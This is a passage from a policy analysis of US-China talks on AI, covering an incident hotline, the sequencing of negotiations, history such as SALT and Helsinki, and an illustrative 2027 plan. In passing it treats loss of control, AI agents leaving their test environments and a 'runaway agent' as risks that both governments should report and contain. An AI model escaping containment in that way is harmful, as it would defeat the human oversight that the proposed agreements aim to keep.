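George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, would leave distillation and AI weapons for later meetings, once trust has grown. Waiting is sensible for distillation, because each government has publicly taken a position that would be hard to abandon.

### Signs that negotiations opened too early

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by AFP, said the real questions about the incident channel are whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end. Officials who cannot answer questions like these are not ready to negotiate, and the problem usually shows in the meetings:

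- The delegations still argue about the agenda after two rounds.
- Negotiators have to ask their capitals about every definition, or come back with instructions that contradict what they said before.
- They reach agreement mainly by deleting definitions and deadlines.
- One side asks for a concession on another subject merely to attend.
- Each government describes the same understanding differently within a day or two of reaching it.

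The last sign has already appeared, over both "super intelligence" and Shenzhen, which suggests that military AI is not ready for a binding text. The incident channel is closer to ready because the remaining issues are mostly practical.

If the signs appear after negotiations open, the chairs can hand the disputed clauses to the technical group and set a date for its report. This is better than a walkout or signing a text that each side reads differently, and the specialists may find that a dispute over a word hides a difference over what each country can test. But the chairs should not wait for perfect agreement on terms. Nineteen months passed between Johnson's first letter and the planned announcement of his trip, and the missiles that most needed a limit first flew a few days before that announcement was due.

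## Ordering the steps and handling setbacks

The delay before SALT I suggests that governments should tackle a dangerous technology early, while they can still limit it, but the Geneva round of 2024 suggests that they should prepare longer. Washington and Beijing have little time to weigh these lessons. Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). The trade truce that protects the AI dialogue ends less than four weeks later.

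### Easy matters or the central danger

George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times in Shenzhen that the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because early results build trust. In AI, easy first steps would include agreeing on a glossary or naming two duty desks. Little would be lost if such a step failed, and success would give officials who favour talks something to show their critics.

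Others would begin with the central danger, that people lose control of the most capable systems. Agreement on easy subjects requires neither side to give anything up, so it is poor evidence that they can agree on hard ones. Discussing easy subjects also takes up the time of the few officials who understand AI. In 2024 Washington and Beijing supported each other's UN resolutions on AI within 15 weeks, but that did not lead to a second round of talks in Geneva.

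If starting with easy matters works, officials who settle a small question should settle the next one faster. The early signs are not encouraging, since the farm trade group met in late November but nobody has confirmed the AI round planned for the same week. The case for starting with the central danger would be stronger if Beijing put loss of control on the agenda and sent people able to discuss it. Beijing has partly done this, as the October article citing Chinese negotiators began with how to grade risks such as a serious loss of control.

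The choice is less stark than it looks, because parts of the central danger are fairly easy to discuss. One example is how to keep AI agents contained during tests. This concerns the accidents that worry both governments most, and neither would have to slow its developers much.

### Leaders or experts

Getting the leaders' approval first makes sense because Chinese ministries rarely take risks with the United States without a signal from the top leadership. In Shenzhen, Xi called the guiding role of diplomacy between heads of state "irreplaceable", according to CNA. A US president can also end a quarrel between departments, such as the one between Bessent and Lutnick.

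But leaders' approval is not enough to make an arrangement work. In mid-November the incident channel was still not operating, and communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If Bessent and He Lifeng are both unreachable, nobody else may have the authority to send a warning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that regular summits are useful only if they create institutions that can settle most disputes without the presidents.

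Who should deal with a stuck question next usually depends on why it is stuck. If engineers have agreed on a sentence but cannot get it approved, they need a leader. If two ministers claim to agree but describe the agreement differently, as happened after Shenzhen, they need experts and a written text. Trump and Xi have already met three times in 2026, so expert work is now scarcer than leaders' meetings.

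Both presidents may also have less time for AI in 2027. Trump will face a Democratic Congress, and Xi has a party leadership congress to prepare. The Miami meeting would be a good place to approve instructions that let the specialists work for most of the year without seeking further approval.

### One step at a time or several together

Taking one step at a time lets each government learn from a small failure before it risks a larger one. But it is slow, and a single blocked step delays every step after it. In the Helsinki process, Western governments instead negotiated military measures alongside other "baskets" on economic and cultural exchanges and human rights (Krepon 1998).

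Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four steps takes three months and has an 80% chance of success. If each step has to wait for the previous one to succeed, the whole series takes a year and officials complete an average of 2.4 steps. If all four begin at once, officials complete an average of 3.2 in three months.

The second figure is too optimistic for the AI dialogue because it assumes that the steps fail independently. All four currently depend on Bessent and He, so one trade dispute could stop them all. Working in parallel helps only if different people run the tracks and can continue when another track stops. A step should wait for an earlier one only when it needs the earlier result. For example, the two duty desks can exchange test messages before anyone defines an incident, but a formal agreement on the line should wait until the desks have used it.

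### Does confidence-building only follow a thaw?

All these orders assume that small steps can improve relations between rivals. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argued that supporters of confidence-building measures had oversold them. In her view, such measures demand the same effort and painstaking negotiation as other solutions and can fail in the same ways, but achieve far less. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher 1998) cites her observation that regional security specialists tend to rename many ordinary state initiatives as confidence-building, which would make the method look more successful than it is.

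Other critics say that rivals agree on confidence-building measures once their political relations have improved, so the measures result from the improvement rather than cause it. There is a good deal of evidence for this in Europe. The Soviet Union accepted inspections under Gorbachev, and Krepon notes that states added surveillance flights, observers inside garrisons and a crisis prevention centre only once the Cold War had begun to thaw. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) found little indication that the European measures gave states confidence in each other's good intentions. Writing about Ukraine, Wolff (2014) saw one painstaking agreement after another unravel, and found little hope in the record of other post-Soviet conflicts.

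Some confidence-building measures require only a shared fear of accidents. *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek 1998) describes how the wartime allies set up military liaison missions in Germany after 1945, ostensibly to improve relations among themselves. The missions outlasted the friendship by more than 40 years and continued even after a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American member, Major Arthur Nicholson, in 1985. Both sides kept them because each could legally watch the other's troops.

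In *No Fair-Weather Instrument*, Schaller reports that the arms control units of European states and Russia kept up fairly constructive working relations when political relations later deteriorated. Those working relations could not prevent a war. In February 2022, Ukraine used the rules that had grown out of the Stockholm Document to ask Russia to explain its troops near the border. Russia's failure to answer within the 48 hours allowed was at least a warning before it invaded less than two weeks later.

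Several writers therefore recommend such measures while relations are hostile. In 2025 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) urged restraint between Russia and Ukraine on matters of mutual interest, despite a profound lack of trust. *Reality Check #1* (Ashford, 2021) called for new measures with China and Russia because the danger of a crisis was growing. These recommendations do not show that the measures would work.

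The critics are probably right that confidence-building rarely changes what a rival wants, but an incident channel does not have to. If the important measures usually come during a thaw, the two governments should use this one quickly. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that the window for preserving the detente "is closing". According to Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI talks integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which suggests that Beijing might suspend them if that relationship failed. Washington should therefore ask first for arrangements that need goodwill to set up but very little of it to keep running.

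### The pace of AI

Eleven years passed between the Helsinki Final Act and the Stockholm Document. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, from one eight-hour day of work to eight. It would be unreasonable to extend the trend over eleven years, which would mean 33 doublings.

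The measure comes mainly from software tasks that a computer can score, and it does not measure danger directly. Its rapid growth is still a problem for anyone drafting an agreement. Suppose an agreement covered only models that could complete 40-hour tasks, and the best model at the signing could manage 16-hour tasks. At this rate, a model would reach the threshold in a little over five months, and the best model a year after the signing could manage 128-hour tasks. The rule would cover nothing at first and might soon cover many ordinary products. A rule about events, such as an agent leaving the environment set up for it, would not go out of date in this way.

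Officials can speed up some of the work. The Washington-Moscow hotline opened 71 days after the two governments signed the agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in December 1987 to prepare joint measurements of nuclear explosions, and specialists made the first one in August 1988. Full-time staff could compare definitions much faster than scholars who meet twice a year.

Drills can also shorten the wait for evidence that a partner answers reliably. If a partner answers ten messages out of ten, one can be 95% confident that it fails to answer less than about 26% of the time. Thirty answers out of thirty bring that limit below 10%. Collecting 30 answers would take almost four years with eight serious warnings a year, but seven months with weekly drills. However, drills measure only ordinary reliability, and cannot show whether a Chinese duty officer will answer when the truth would embarrass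 a minister.

Some steps will stay slow because Congress takes time to approve an agreement, Chinese ministries have to clear their position with the party leadership, and verification equipment needs years of research. If a training limit has to wait five years for that equipment, AI systems will go through 15 doublings first at the present rate, so the slow approach fails for that kind of limit. The two governments can start the research now, but until the equipment is ready they will have to rely on national safeguards and on whatever restraint each thinks is in its own interest.

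A frightening accident could lead the two governments to reach agreement sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Officials cannot plan on such an event, but they can have a draft agreement ready in case one occurs.

### How talks stopped in 2022, 2024 and 1980

On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks between defence policy officials, and military meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, illegal migrants, cross-border crime and legal assistance.

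The contacts resumed at very different speeds. Climate talks restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. The presidents did not agree to restore the military meetings until November 2023, and the theatre commanders first spoke in September 2024. Washington had wanted the military meetings more than Beijing did, so Beijing could punish it by cancelling them at little loss to itself. Beijing could then offer to restore them in return for a better atmosphere.

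China used a narrower measure on July 17, 2024, when its foreign ministry said it had postponed a new round of talks on arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. China gave up almost nothing by suspending the talks, since the two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and American officials had already complained that Beijing had given no substantive answer to their proposals.

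Other contacts continued. China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific that September. In November Xi accepted the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, although the arms control talks were still suspended. A government can evidently punish a rival in one forum and agree with it in another. This supports running several tracks at once, but the events of 2022 show that a large enough dispute can stop many of them on the same day.

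The United States halted its own ratification of SALT II. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979 to limit long-range missiles and bombers. It was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

Much of the arrangement survived anyway. The hotline stayed open, and Carter used it to protest to Brezhnev about Afghanistan. The US-Soviet commission that handled complaints about compliance kept meeting. Neither government wanted to face a rival with no limits, so both said they would respect the treaty's limits, and they largely did until November 1986, when the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded one of them.

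All three suspensions had causes outside the talks. Better meetings would not have prevented them, although talks that both governments found useful fared better than those only one wanted. Taiwan is the most likely cause of another suspension. Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, said on 3 December 2026 that Taiwan was the core of Beijing's four red lines, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即* (2026).

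### Ways to keep a channel open

A fixed date makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a meeting may not have happened. They noticed the lack of news about a November AI exchange because the September announcements had set a date for it. A date does not guarantee a meeting, even when both sides have formally confirmed it, as United Daily News reported they had for 27 November. A date is more useful with a fallback, such as a video meeting within 30 days if either side cannot attend. The US-Soviet compliance commission had to meet at least twice a year and had a list of complaints to work through, so there was always a reason to meet.

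Technical staff below the political level attract less attention, and cancelling their meetings sends a weaker message. Schaller's evidence suggests that they can keep working when relations are bad. But their low rank protects them only partly, because Beijing cancelled the working-level talks on safety at sea in 2022 along with the more senior ones. Staff also need standing permission to talk, because political disputes will stop them too if a minister has to approve every call.

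The two governments could also agree in advance to keep the incident line open. One published sentence would be enough: "Neither government will suspend the incident line because of a dispute on another subject." Nobody could enforce it, but a government that closed the line over such a dispute would be breaking its own written promise. Beijing had made no such promise when it suspended talks in 2024.

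Beijing would probably refuse to extend such a promise to the whole AI dialogue, because it would lose a way to protest over Taiwan. Washington should accept that, since China has less need to cut the line that carries warnings if it can protest by cancelling a meeting of ministers. This promise seems the most valuable of the three protections. The daily test question would quickly show whether both sides were keeping it.

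None of these measures will help for long if only Washington values the channel. Useful warnings are the best way to make Beijing value it too. If an American warning helps a Chinese hospital avoid damage, officials in Beijing have their own reason to keep the channel open.

### A twelve-month plan from December 2026

January will be a bad month for new proposals. The new Congress takes office, the trade truce ends on the 10th and public comment on the chip rule closes on the 19th. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States expires on the 27th, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Washington has also announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. On 30 November it warned American companies about growing risks in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry called the warning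 "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

The plan below therefore aims for one short text in December. It is an illustration written from Washington's side, with invented targets.

| Step | Start when | Product | Sign of success | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami text, December | The two staffs have exchanged a draft | One paragraph that names both duty desks, dates the next round and keeps the line open during other disputes | Both governments publish the same words within two days | Only one publishes them: return to private contacts |
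| Opening the line, January to March | Each government has named its desk | Test messages, a daily question and one rehearsal at night | A useful answer within 15 minutes in nine of ten surprise tests | Two weeks pass without an answer: ask privately why, and keep sending |
| Public incident report, March | Washington has told Beijing in January that it is coming | An American account of one serious incident | A Chinese account, or detailed questions, by the summer | No reply comes: publish another report but offer no visits |
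| List of events, March to June | One rehearsal has worked | A short list of events that each side must report at once | The two staffs sort ten invented incidents separately and agree on at least eight | They agree on fewer than six: give the definitions to a Track 1.5 group |
| Testing and containment, July to September | Both desks use the list | A joint statement on testing models and containing them during training | Each side names the developers it covers, and engineers test one public model together | One side demands a concession on chips: drop the statement and keep the line |
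| Formal text, October to December | The line has worked for six months | An executive agreement on the incident line | The Chinese and English texts match | Definitions are still in dispute after two rounds: sign only the technical procedures |

Several steps overlap because they do not depend on each other's results. The list of events comes after a rehearsal because people who have tried to write a warning know which words cause trouble. Eight matches out of ten is a reasonable target because two staffs with an even chance of matching on each case would reach it only about 5% of the time. If the two staffs match on only six or seven, they can discuss the differences and sort a new set of cases.

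American laboratories would have to agree by February to report to the federal duty desk. Otherwise, the first rehearsal would start with information that the desk might never receive in practice. The plan leaves out limits on training and rules on weapons, which need better verification or different negotiators.

The Miami text is the step most likely to fail, because the staffs have only days to prepare it. If it isn't ready for the summit, Bessent and He could exchange letters with the same wording in January. They should avoid putting the wording in the document that extends the trade truce, since it might then expire with the truce. Qiu's speech may help a little. He called for 2027 to be a "year of implementation", according to Lianhe Zaobao, and a Chinese official could present the naming of a duty desk as an example of implementation.

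The autumn is also uncertain because Chinese officials may avoid signing anything with the United States in the weeks before the next party congress (the last was in October 2022). The formal text could wait until December without much harm if the line already works.

### A new chip rule in April

Suppose the Commerce Department extends its limits on rented computing power to more countries on 6 April 2027. By then the line has been running for ten weeks, Washington has published its incident report, and the two staffs are halfway through the list of events.

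China's response to the November rule is the best available guide to what might follow. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its mineral export ban. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. In the same period, Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who favours selling advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* found no evidence that these moves were connected. It quoted Zhou Mi, a commerce ministry researcher, as saying that Beijing was "having some patience" but had many options.

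Beijing might be less patient the next time, because a wider rule would threaten more of the computing power that China rents abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in the same article, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. But Xi wants stable relations before the party congress, which would give him a reason for restraint. A hard test of the plan would be a case in which Beijing ends the mineral suspension and cancels the AI round due in May.

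- **A few hours before the announcement.** Bessent tells He about the rule by telephone. He does not use the incident line, which should carry nothing about trade.
- **Day 2.** Beijing cancels the May round. Washington cancels nothing in return, says that it will keep sending warnings and offers a video meeting in June.
- **Day 3.** The American duty officer sends the daily question as usual. If the Chinese desk answers, the line has survived, and the rehearsal planned for May goes ahead.
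- **Week 3.** The engineers finish sorting the invented incidents in writing, if Beijing allows it. If not, the Americans complete their half and keep it.
- **End of June.** If the dialogue has resumed, testing and containment move to the autumn and the formal text to 2028. If it has not, Washington puts off the joint model test but keeps the line and its public reports.

Beijing might offer to restore the AI round if Washington withdrew the rule. American negotiators should refuse, because a concession would make suspending AI talks a good way to win trade disputes. They can still discuss the rule in the trade consultations, and revise it if China or American companies make a good case for changing it.

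If the daily question goes unanswered for two weeks, someone who knows He's staff should ask whether they have orders not to reply or have left the desk unstaffed. The United States should keep sending warnings either way, because they take little effort to send and an unread message about a runaway agent would at least show later that Washington had not tried to hide it. But Washington should stop relying on the line in a crisis, and Bessent should find another official in Beijing who will take a call at night.
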